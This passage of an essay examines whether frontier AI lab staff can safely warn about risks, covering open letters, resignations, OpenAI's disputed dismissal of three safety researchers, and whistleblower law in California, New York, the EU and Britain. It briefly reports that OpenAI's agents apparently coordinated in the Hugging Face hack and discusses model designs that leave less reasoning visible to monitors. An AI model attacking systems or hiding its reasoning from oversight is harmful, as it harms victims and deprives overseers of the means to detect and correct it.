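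The staff who signed early had slightly less protection, because they could not know that their chief executives would come to agree with them. OpenAI dismissed Wang about two months later, but it did not dismiss many other signatories, so her signature alone is unlikely to be the reason.

"We Will Not Be Divided", a letter from February 2026, is a better test of dissent because the signatories wanted their employers to refuse a powerful customer. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. Within days OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained safeguards on both points. Google later signed the deal that Alex Turner and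 the April petitioners opposed.

Staff at two rival labs could therefore publicly support a third, which would be unusual in most industries. But they did not get the joint refusal they had asked for. A lab that expects to go ahead anyway loses little by letting its staff sign a letter, and may benefit if signing makes them less inclined to resign.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic before he warned in public that some of the people building AI saw a real chance that it would kill everyone. He did both days after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation of the Hugging Face hack in late August 2026. The investigation revealed how OpenAI's agents had worked together, and Coxon told *The Wall Street Journal* that reading it was "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment".

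He left before his equity vested and about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. He probably gave up less than the average employee's holding of almost $44 million, but even a small fraction of that would be a lot of money to most people.

Coxon may not have had to resign to say this. Evan Hubinger gave an equally stark warning, and criticised Anthropic too, while still working there. Coxon's resignation may have mattered more for how people received his warning. When an employee with millions of dollars in shares says that AI is dangerous, a sceptic can reply that she is still building it, or even that she is advertising how powerful her company's product is. The sceptic cannot easily say either about someone who has just given up his shares.

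The warning spread widely and drew lawmakers' attention. Within days Amodei and Altman had endorsed pacing, and on 12 September Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Coxon probably deserves some of the credit, but METR's report and the July letter had also added to the pressure for these changes, and the hack had alarmed people well outside the industry.

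Others have spoken most freely when leaving or after they left. The same week as the engineer's post, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI resigned and wrote in *The New York Times* that the company's plan for advertising in ChatGPT created "a potential for manipulating users". Will DePue left OpenAI in April 2026 and later wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* in The Indian Express. OpenAI's standard exit papers before May 2024 would have barred both of them for life from criticising the company.

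Freedom from exit clauses is therefore useful even if serving staff stay quiet, because former staff can speak publicly. But their warnings often come late, and they can no longer see what the lab is doing.

### Papers that need permission

Publication review lets a lab limit what serving staff say without punishing them. If managers hold a paper for six months or ask for another approval, the researcher keeps her job and the public never learns that the paper exists.

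Researchers at Google DeepMind complained to the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the company was holding papers back for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind replied that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to research elsewhere. A person close to the company denied that the company had blocked work on security weaknesses, and said it routinely published such work after giving the affected developers notice. Both accounts may be accurate, since a lab can publish many papers about security and still hold back one that would annoy a competitor.

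WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI might do to jobs and the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but also had to take responsibility for outcomes, because it was putting the technology into the world. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the team's work as rigorous.

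Kwon has a point, since OpenAI has a product it can change and a university economist who predicts mass unemployment does not. But a company can publish evidence of a problem while working on it, and doing so would help outsiders judge its solutions.

Outsiders can hardly settle these disputes because they cannot read the papers that a lab did not publish. A lab could help by reporting each year how many papers it delayed or refused, and whether the reason was security, commercial secrecy or something else. Researchers might then find that most refusals were routine and defensible.

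### How OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers

Balesni, Korbak and Wang all worked on AI safety. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get several companies to agree on preserving people's ability to monitor their models.

Over the summer, some people at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Such a model might be more capable, but researchers would have less to read when investigating why it had misbehaved. OpenAI staff had used their agents' written reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

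Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

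Greenblatt had a second connection with OpenAI. METR had hired him to help analyse the records of the attack, so Korbak was in touch with him through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Security staff questioned several people, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About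 a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them.

### What each side says

The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different explanation and put nothing in writing.

| | What they say OpenAI told them | Their reply | What OpenAI has said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the only reason |
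| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets and removed sensitive details from what he sent | It has not publicly said what he shared |
| Jasmine Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once | It had no problem with the access itself |

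On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied being the source for *The Information*, and said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. In most of the letter, they called on OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring, honour its promise to bring in outside assessors, and let its safety researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR.

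They went further on X. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" and called the stated reasons a pretext, ABC News reports. Korbak wrote that he believed he had lost his job because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its first statement said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The statement also alleged a pattern of misconduct. After the letter appeared, OpenAI's research leaders said in a statement printed by The Indian Express (2026) that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything the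 letter described. They wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns, that its staff have highly critical debates about safety every day, and that it is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They also said they were "deeply sad" about the outcome and had valued the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas.

The company also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. According to Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, the company does not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in his dismissal meeting, unless the manager described the reason badly or Korbak misunderstood.

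### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. It says it generally keeps individual employment matters private, which is a normal policy and sometimes protects the employee. But Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, which would not expose them to anyone else. A letter might give them material for a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer would have good reason to advise against it.

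The researchers cannot prove that they never shared a secret. Any automatically deleted messages can no longer support or refute their denial. Greenblatt says he never gives confidential information to reporters, but that does not establish what the three told him.

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on careers and global problems, thinks the stated reasons were weak and probably a pretext, partly because each person was given a different one even though the meetings were simultaneous. This is a fair point, but an honest leak investigation could produce the same pattern. Investigators who search three people's phones and email records for one leak may well find three different breaches. The employer would then have to decide whether each breach was serious enough for dismissal, and it might hold the meetings at the same time to stop the first person from warning the others.

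OpenAI also had reason to worry about its secrets. For years, anyone there with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, and employees had complained to executives and the board about it. In August 2026 the company reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security. In October it disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and federal agents arrested a former OpenAI engineer and charged him with planting it. A company in this position might see a self-deleting private chat as far more sinister than it would have a year earlier.

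The strongest evidence for the researchers is that much of the conduct they describe was part of their jobs. OpenAI appointed Korbak to work with METR, which had brought in Greenblatt. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had told senior people about his proposal. If both researchers are right, OpenAI would need to show that they said something they should not have, and using an unapproved app would seem a small offence by comparison.

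According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni said part of him wished for a less political explanation, that OpenAI had merely run the investigation badly out of "paranoia and lack of sleep". He added that it was hard not to become cynical when OpenAI had said nothing that made sense to him.

An investigation of this kind can affect safety staff most even if nobody intends it to. The leaked story concerned a design that made a model harder to monitor. Safety researchers were the most worried about that and had the most contact with outside safety groups, so investigators looking for a source would probably start with them. OpenAI questioned other people too. The researchers' account would look much stronger if some of those people had used Signal in the same way, had not raised safety concerns, and kept their jobs, while OpenAI's account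 would look much stronger if it had dismissed people on its product teams for similar conduct.

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the representatives wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. By late November there appears to have been no public reply, lawsuit, settlement or independent finding. Outsiders cannot tell from the evidence so far whether the three broke a serious rule, and OpenAI could have made that much easier to judge by naming the rule.

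Competition probably mattered whichever account is right. *The Wall Street Journal* describes model designs as secrets that could decide who wins an enormous commercial race. In this case the same fact was both a trade secret and a safety problem, because outsiders could not judge how hard a model was to monitor without learning something about its design. The value of silence to the lab, *b* in the earlier condition, was very high. OpenAI was willing to lose three sought-after safety specialists and accept weeks of bad publicity, although its executives may not have expected so much publicity.

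### Earlier dismissals with disputed reasons

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team. He had written a memo about weak security and shared it with board members. OpenAI later dismissed him and said the main reason was that he had leaked information in a planning document he sent to outside researchers six months earlier. According to his account in *openai 8 the right to warn*, OpenAI told him that the security memo was why he was dismissed rather than just warned.

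If this account is right, he had broken a rule, or the company thought he had, but he would have kept his job if he had not also complained to the board. The same could be true of the three researchers in 2026. An employer can have a genuine reason to discipline someone and still choose a harsher penalty because it is tired of their objections.

In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Her case shares little with the others beyond an objection to company policy and a disputed reason for dismissal. Three disputes in about two and a half years at a company with thousands of employees do not establish a policy of retaliation, but employees deciding whether to speak will notice them.

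Many people at OpenAI have complained internally without any reported punishment. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the House members' letter, which cites *The New York Times*, executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Those employees seem to have been free to object, but it did little good.

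### What the dismissals did to colleagues

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and people who felt unaffected would have had less reason to contact him. But his claim is plausible even if OpenAI's account is completely true. The company has not explained what the three did wrong, so a colleague who also talks to METR cannot tell whether she is doing the same thing, and her safest course is to say less than the rules allow.

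OpenAI could reduce this fear without reopening the case. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. The rules might list the approved messaging apps, the subjects that need permission and who can give it. They would also protect the company, because an employee punished for breaking a clear rule would find it much harder to claim that she was really punished for her opinions.

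Outside assessors were supposed to reduce the need for staff to risk their jobs by revealing a lab's internal work, because the assessors could see that work for themselves. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The four organisations will get access to some unreleased models, data and monitoring systems, and to researchers who can answer questions, which is a good deal more than outsiders usually get.

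The agreements also limit what the assessors can learn from staff and pass on. Apollo may publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. He welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the most important thing to check.

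All three dismissed researchers say OpenAI has retreated from that promise. Balesni says that in his last week he already saw auditors bargaining over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the agreements balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the assessors' independence.

Some limits are hard to avoid. Anthropic has given METR staff what it calls employee-like access and tells its employees to share information with them, but it excludes model designs because it thinks the risk of a leak is too high. Balesni and Korbak were worried about the design of a model. An employee with the same worry might not be allowed to explain it fully, even at a lab that encourages staff to talk to assessors.

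Wang fears that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on." Auditors can read logs and test models, but they need staff to tell them which logs are worth reading.

### Should safety researchers publicly back a halt?

Some people outside the labs think safety researchers have a duty to say much more than they do, including that companies should stop developing more powerful AI until they know how to control it. If these researchers privately think the work is too dangerous to continue, their silence reassures lawmakers who assume that experts would object if something were badly wrong. Each researcher who speaks out also makes it a little easier for others to do the same.

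Wiblin wants staff to criticise their companies loudly and sometimes to resign in public, because governments may act too slowly. He thinks this has worked well for the modest effort involved, partly because many people at the labs want to do the right thing and partly because executives fear losing staff who decide they work for the bad guys. From Anthropic, he cites a draft federal law that the company had been circulating privately. It would have made it very hard for the government to halt a dangerous project and would have overridden several state laws. After heavy public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft, and Wiblin urged its employees to keep up the pressure.

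Many lab employees think a halt would be a mistake, so they do not back one. A common argument is that only the more careful companies would stop, leaving the less careful ones with the most powerful systems. Supporters answer that they want an agreement that binds everyone, which is why the July letter asked for an international effort. An employee may still doubt that governments could enforce such an agreement, or think that a failed attempt would leave the careful labs behind.

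Others argue that safety researchers need the newest models, which is one reason Anthropic has given for building them. Researchers could not study written chains of reasoning until models produced them, and some failures may appear only in more capable systems. Critics of this argument reply that researchers already lack the time to study all the dangerous behaviour available to them, as the Hugging Face attack suggests, and could make good use of a few years with existing models.

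Some employees expect AI to do more good than harm, or think the risk is real but small. Someone who believes that a halt would delay cures for serious diseases by a decade will want strong evidence before supporting one. There are many positions between a halt and business as usual. In their letter, the dismissed researchers asked for models that people can monitor and for outside assessors. Wang separately said that her "overriding concern" was that development was moving too fast.

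Staff who favour a halt may still keep quiet for tactical reasons. A researcher might think her managers will listen to her about a particular test only if they do not see her as an opponent of the whole company. This can be good judgement, but it can also become an excuse, because there will always be another test she needs to save her influence for.

The number of researchers who stay silent is therefore a poor guide to how many are afraid to speak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers support a halt, and that 200 of them say so publicly while the other 100 are too afraid. One in eight of the 800 silent researchers is then hiding an opinion out of fear. If 600 supported a halt and 400 of them were too afraid to say so, outsiders would still see 200 public supporters and 800 silent researchers, but half of the silent ones would be afraid.

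An anonymous survey could tell them apart, if staff trusted it. It would also help to know how many more employees supported pacing after Amodei and Altman endorsed it in September. A sudden rise would suggest some had been waiting until it was safe to speak, although others might just have followed their bosses. Comparing serving staff with those who have left and sold their shares would be less reliable, since people who favour a halt are probably more likely to leave.

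Even sincere disagreement is not completely independent of the job. Most people who think building frontier AI is wrong do not apply to frontier labs. Those who join spend years among colleagues who think the work is worth doing, and they hold much of their wealth in the company's shares. This does not make their arguments wrong, but it means that even a lab with no norms against speaking out might employ very few people who would call for it to stop.

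## Whether the law protects staff when bargaining power does not

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 even though other labs wanted their skills. Many lab employees have less bargaining power than those three had. Some people conclude that staff who know about dangers need legal rights, which a lab has to respect even if it could easily replace them.

Thirteen current and former lab employees argued along these lines in June 2024, less than three weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements became public. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

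1. The company will not forbid criticism that concerns risk, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. Current and former staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. They can also raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

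The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company. The signatories accepted that staff should try an anonymous channel first once an adequate one exists, but wanted staff to be free to go public until then. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. For example, a memo showing that managers cut a test short is confidential, but it would not help anyone build a model.

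They turned to the companies because they thought the law would not help. Ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", they wrote, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. In 2024 a researcher who thought a model was too dangerous to release usually could not point to a regulation, as a chemical plant worker who reports a missing safety valve usually can.

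Seven people signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" by name, and six signed anonymously. Of the seven, only Neel Nanda still worked at a frontier lab. All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names. Those four had good outside options by any normal standard, but competition for researchers had not made them feel safe enough to sign openly.

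### What California protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first American frontier AI law to give lab staff rights of their own. It followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested. The report argued that clear whistleblower protections could reveal more than companies choose to publish.

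SB 53 covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. That includes someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities, but probably not an engineer who makes training run faster and happens to see an alarming result.

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules for labs. Those rules require a large lab to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without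 meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

This partly answers the complaint in the 2024 letter, because a lab that breaks its own published safety promises now breaks the law. But the lab decides what to promise. If its framework promises "appropriate" testing, an employee will find it hard to show a breach. A lab that weakens its framework also weakens its staff's protection, though it must publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

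Under SB 53, the employee may take her report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list excludes journalists and outside assessors such as METR, so an employee who tells METR more than her lab allows cannot rely on SB 53.

If the lab retaliates, she can sue. She must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the lab's action against her. The lab must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons had she not reported anything. This rule matters a great deal in cases like OpenAI's dismissals, where the employer gives one reason and the employee suspects another. A judge can also order the lab to stop retaliating during the case, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues. If she wins, the court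 can make the lab pay her legal fees.

California's general whistleblower law still protects staff outside the covered group when they report illegal conduct, but not when they report dangers that break no law. An employer that violates it can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, on top of anything else she can recover, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). That penalty would do little to deter a lab whose average employee holds tens of millions of dollars in shares.

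SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so it would not have helped the Google staff who objected to the Pentagon deal. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still credits the law with protecting internal reports and making employers post notices of these rights. The notices could matter more than they seem to, because workers generally know little about which contract terms a court would enforce.

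### The securities rule and other states

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies, so the whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's agreements could use it. The SEC can fine a company for the wording of a contract alone.

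But the rule protects reports that someone has misled investors or otherwise broken securities law. A report about a dangerous model qualifies only if it alleges such a violation, for example that the lab told shareholders it had tested the model properly when it had not. If an employer punishes an employee for making a qualifying report to the SEC in writing, she can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Anthropic's listing also brings its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress.

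New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and has no counterpart to SB 53's section on employees. Staff there can instead use the state's general whistleblower law, which covers any practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. They must normally try to tell their employer before going to a public body. Illinois extended its general whistleblower law to similar dangers in 2025, so lab staff in both states have some protection under general law if they warn the authorities.

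### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects whistleblowers, and it has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff, and none of them can sign away their rights under it. They may report a suspected breach inside the company or to the authorities, and the AI Act makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising general-purpose models. They may also go public in some circumstances. Remedies vary by country, but an employer that punishes a whistleblower must prove that it had another reason.

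In Britain, by contrast, the Employment Rights Act 1996 lets a worker make a protected disclosure about danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. She must reasonably believe that the information tends to show the danger and that disclosing it is in the public interest. Section 43J voids any agreement with her employer, including DeepMind's lifetime clause, to the extent that it would stop her from making such a disclosure. If her employer dismisses her for the disclosure, she can claim compensation with no upper limit.

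The danger must be "likely", which British tribunals have read as more probable than not. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe would struggle to meet that test. Her lawyer could argue that the model is already exposing people to danger, even if it will probably never hurt them, but nobody knows whether a tribunal would agree.

### An engineer who thinks a test was cut short

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, tests whether her lab's models can break into computer networks. The lab planned four weeks of tests on its newest model but released it after one. The early results worried her, but as far as she knows, no law required the other three weeks. She wants to tell a regulator, and then a newspaper if the regulator does nothing.

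| Where Ruth works | Telling a regulator | Then telling a newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| California | Protected if she reasonably believes that the danger is catastrophic, or that the lab broke its own framework | Not protected |
| New York | Protected if she reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger, usually after telling the lab | Not protected |
| Anywhere in the US, if she thinks the lab misled investors | Protected if she tells the SEC | Not protected |
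| European Union | Protected if she reasonably believes the lab breached the AI Act | Protected if the authorities take no appropriate action, normally within three months, or if the danger is imminent or manifest |
| Britain | Protected if people are likely to be in danger and the matter falls within that regulator's remit | Possibly protected if she has already told the lab or a regulator and going to the press was reasonable |

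Ruth should first check her belief that the lab broke no law. In California, if the lab's published framework committed it to finishing these tests before release, stopping early was a violation, and she can report it without showing that 50 people might die. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so she might reasonably think that one week of testing fell short. She can be wrong in either place, as long as she has good reasons for what she believes.

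If the lab complied with every rule, the European directive no longer helps her. California law still might, but only for a very large danger. British law would protect her for a smaller one, but Britain has no general AI regulator, so she may have trouble finding one to tell. The Health and Safety Executive deals with dangers to the public from people's work, but it would need persuading that a language model is one of them. She could instead tell her employer, which would also strengthen her position if she later went to the press.

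American law does not protect a lab employee for taking her concerns to a newspaper, and doing so could remove some of the protection she already had. If a California lab is accused of retaliating against her for reporting to the attorney general, it has to prove that it had an independent reason to dismiss her. If she has since given confidential test results to a reporter, that disclosure gives the lab such a reason.

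Ruth may also learn very little from the attorney general. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, and the attorney general only has to publish anonymised, aggregated information about them, once a year from 2027. Confidentiality protects Ruth, but it also means the public could use the model for months without hearing of her report. If she worked in Paris or London, she would have at least a reasonable legal argument for telling the public herself.

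DeepMind's British staff, who had the harshest known clause in their contracts, may therefore have a stronger right to tell the press about a danger than San Francisco researchers with no such clause. But none of these laws would protect Ruth if she wrote an essay arguing that her lab is reckless or that everyone should stop building larger models, unless the essay also disclosed something the law covers.

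### The bill in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would help Ruth with her first step. It would protect staff who report a lab's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report breaches of federal law or security weaknesses that might let a foreign country steal a lab's technology. No contract could waive these rights. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that the Act would cover former employees and independent contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

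In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue for the bill with an example much like Ruth's. A lab's tests show that its new model can carry out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage. Under pressure to match its rivals, the lab adds weak safeguards, releases the model and misrepresents the tests in public. Bullock and Arnold, writing before SB 53 passed, doubted that an employee fired for telling a government agency would have any legal recourse.

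SB 53 has since closed part of this gap. Damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below the law's $1 billion threshold, so the danger alone might not qualify. But the law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a lab follows its framework, so the employee could probably report the lie. If the lab had said nothing about the tests, she might have no protection. The federal bill would cover her either way, as long as the danger was specific enough.

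Bullock and Arnold also argue that the bill places very little burden on companies. It does not delay products or require any tests, and a company complies by not punishing people. They note that some commentators who usually oppose AI regulation have reacted favourably to such protections.

A company might object that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a report to make herself harder to fire. Requiring her to reasonably believe what she reports discourages this but does not prevent it. Companies also worry about trade secrets, so the bill covers only reports made to government officials or within the company. That limit makes the bill easier to pass, but less useful to an employee who no longer trusts either the government or the company.

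Other critics could say that the bill is too narrow for the risks that matter most. Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that it probably would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. A researcher who fears that the model after next will be impossible to control has no specific danger to report yet, and by the time she does, it may be too late. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) are more optimistic about the wording. They point out that federal employees have worked under the same standard for decades, and that courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before reporting a danger.

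The bill had not passed by early November 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the Senate voted in July not to begin debating the defence bill, for reasons unrelated to AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In late September, Grassley tried to get the original bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block.

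Another bill could weaken the protection staff already have. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of its backers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November and a vote as early as December. If Congress replaced SB 53 without passing protections at least as strong, California's lab staff would be worse off.

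### Reporting inside the lab

SB 53 requires any frontier lab with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The lab must give whoever made a report monthly updates on its response. It must also share reports at least once a quarter with its directors and senior officers, except anyone a report accuses. This could be a real improvement for a board that has had trouble learning about safety problems from its chief executive.

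OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy is much like California law in that it permits reports to outside authorities but not to journalists. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was public and Anthropic's was not, so a candidate could at least read OpenAI's before accepting an offer.

Staff cannot learn from a published policy whether a report would change anything. Andreas Kirsch's formal disclosure at Google and the internal warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack seem to have had little effect. A lab that wanted staff to trust its reporting channel could publish how many reports it received, how many led to changes, and how many of the people who made them still worked there a year later.

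Even a report that leads to no action can help the person who made it. It gives her a dated record that managers knew of her concern before they disciplined her, which is useful evidence if she has to show that the report contributed to their decision.

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied past whistleblowers to work out what a government office for AI whistleblowing should offer. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Where the record was unclear, they gave a range by counting the unknown cases one way and then the other.

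At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seem to have had moral motives. A third or more also had a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive. People have good reason to describe their motives as noble, so the researchers compared accounts from different sources and looked at what each person stood to gain. Their finding fits the lab staff who gave up or risked equity to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, put nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

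Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers, and 43% to 57% suffered career damage. Four received death threats. But between 17% and 30% ended up with better careers, and some saw little change. In at least 40% of cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report. This doubt, which a law against retaliation does not address, was about as common as fear of retaliation.

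Half of them first reported the problem internally, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside. Internal channels had apparently failed many of them. Laws that protect staff only when they report to managers or officials would leave some unprotected when they finally get a response.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only whistleblowers who succeeded, most of them famous. It leaves out people who spoke up and were ignored, and people who kept quiet. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, but anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous, so that figure is probably weak evidence of what most people would want. The study is better evidence of what whistleblowing involves than of how common any of it is.

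Beri and Baker recommend a well-staffed office that accepts anonymous reports, advises people before they commit to reporting, and pays them a share of any fine. They suggest starting with the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays, and perhaps offering more for AI because lab staff have so much to lose. The reward should stay below the fine, or a company and an employee could break the law together, pay the fine and split the profit.

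Rewards on this model would require much larger fines than AI laws now impose. SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even if California paid 30%, Ruth would get at most $300,000 for reporting a violation. A 30% reward would replace the $10 million in unvested shares that Ben stood to lose only if the fine were about $33 million. A tip is also unlikely to earn a reward. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 25,000 tips and paid 47 people, roughly one award for every 530 tips, although many of the tips must have been worthless.

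A share of a fine also gives staff nothing when their employer has broken no law, and the 2024 letter raised concerns about those cases. A government could pay for useful warnings whether or not they led to a penalty, but officials would then have to decide how much a warning was worth if the disaster never happened.

### Who can afford to use a right

Ben, from the earlier example, faced a 50% chance of being fired and losing $10 million in unvested shares if he criticised his lab while employed there, an expected loss of $5 million. Suppose he makes a protected report to a regulator instead, and that if he were fired, a $500,000 lawsuit would give him a 60% chance of recovering the full $10 million. Being fired would then cost him $4.5 million on average, and his expected loss would fall to about $2.3 million. If the prospect of a lawsuit also made the lab reluctant to fire him, and the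 risk fell from 50% to 20%, his expected loss would be $900,000.

These numbers are invented, and a court might not award him the full value of shares he had not yet earned. But they show how a right can help someone who never goes to court, provided the lab believes he would sue. That is easier to believe of a researcher with savings and a good lawyer. A junior tester with rent to pay may have to settle early, and a tester whose visa depends on her job may have to leave the country before her case is heard.

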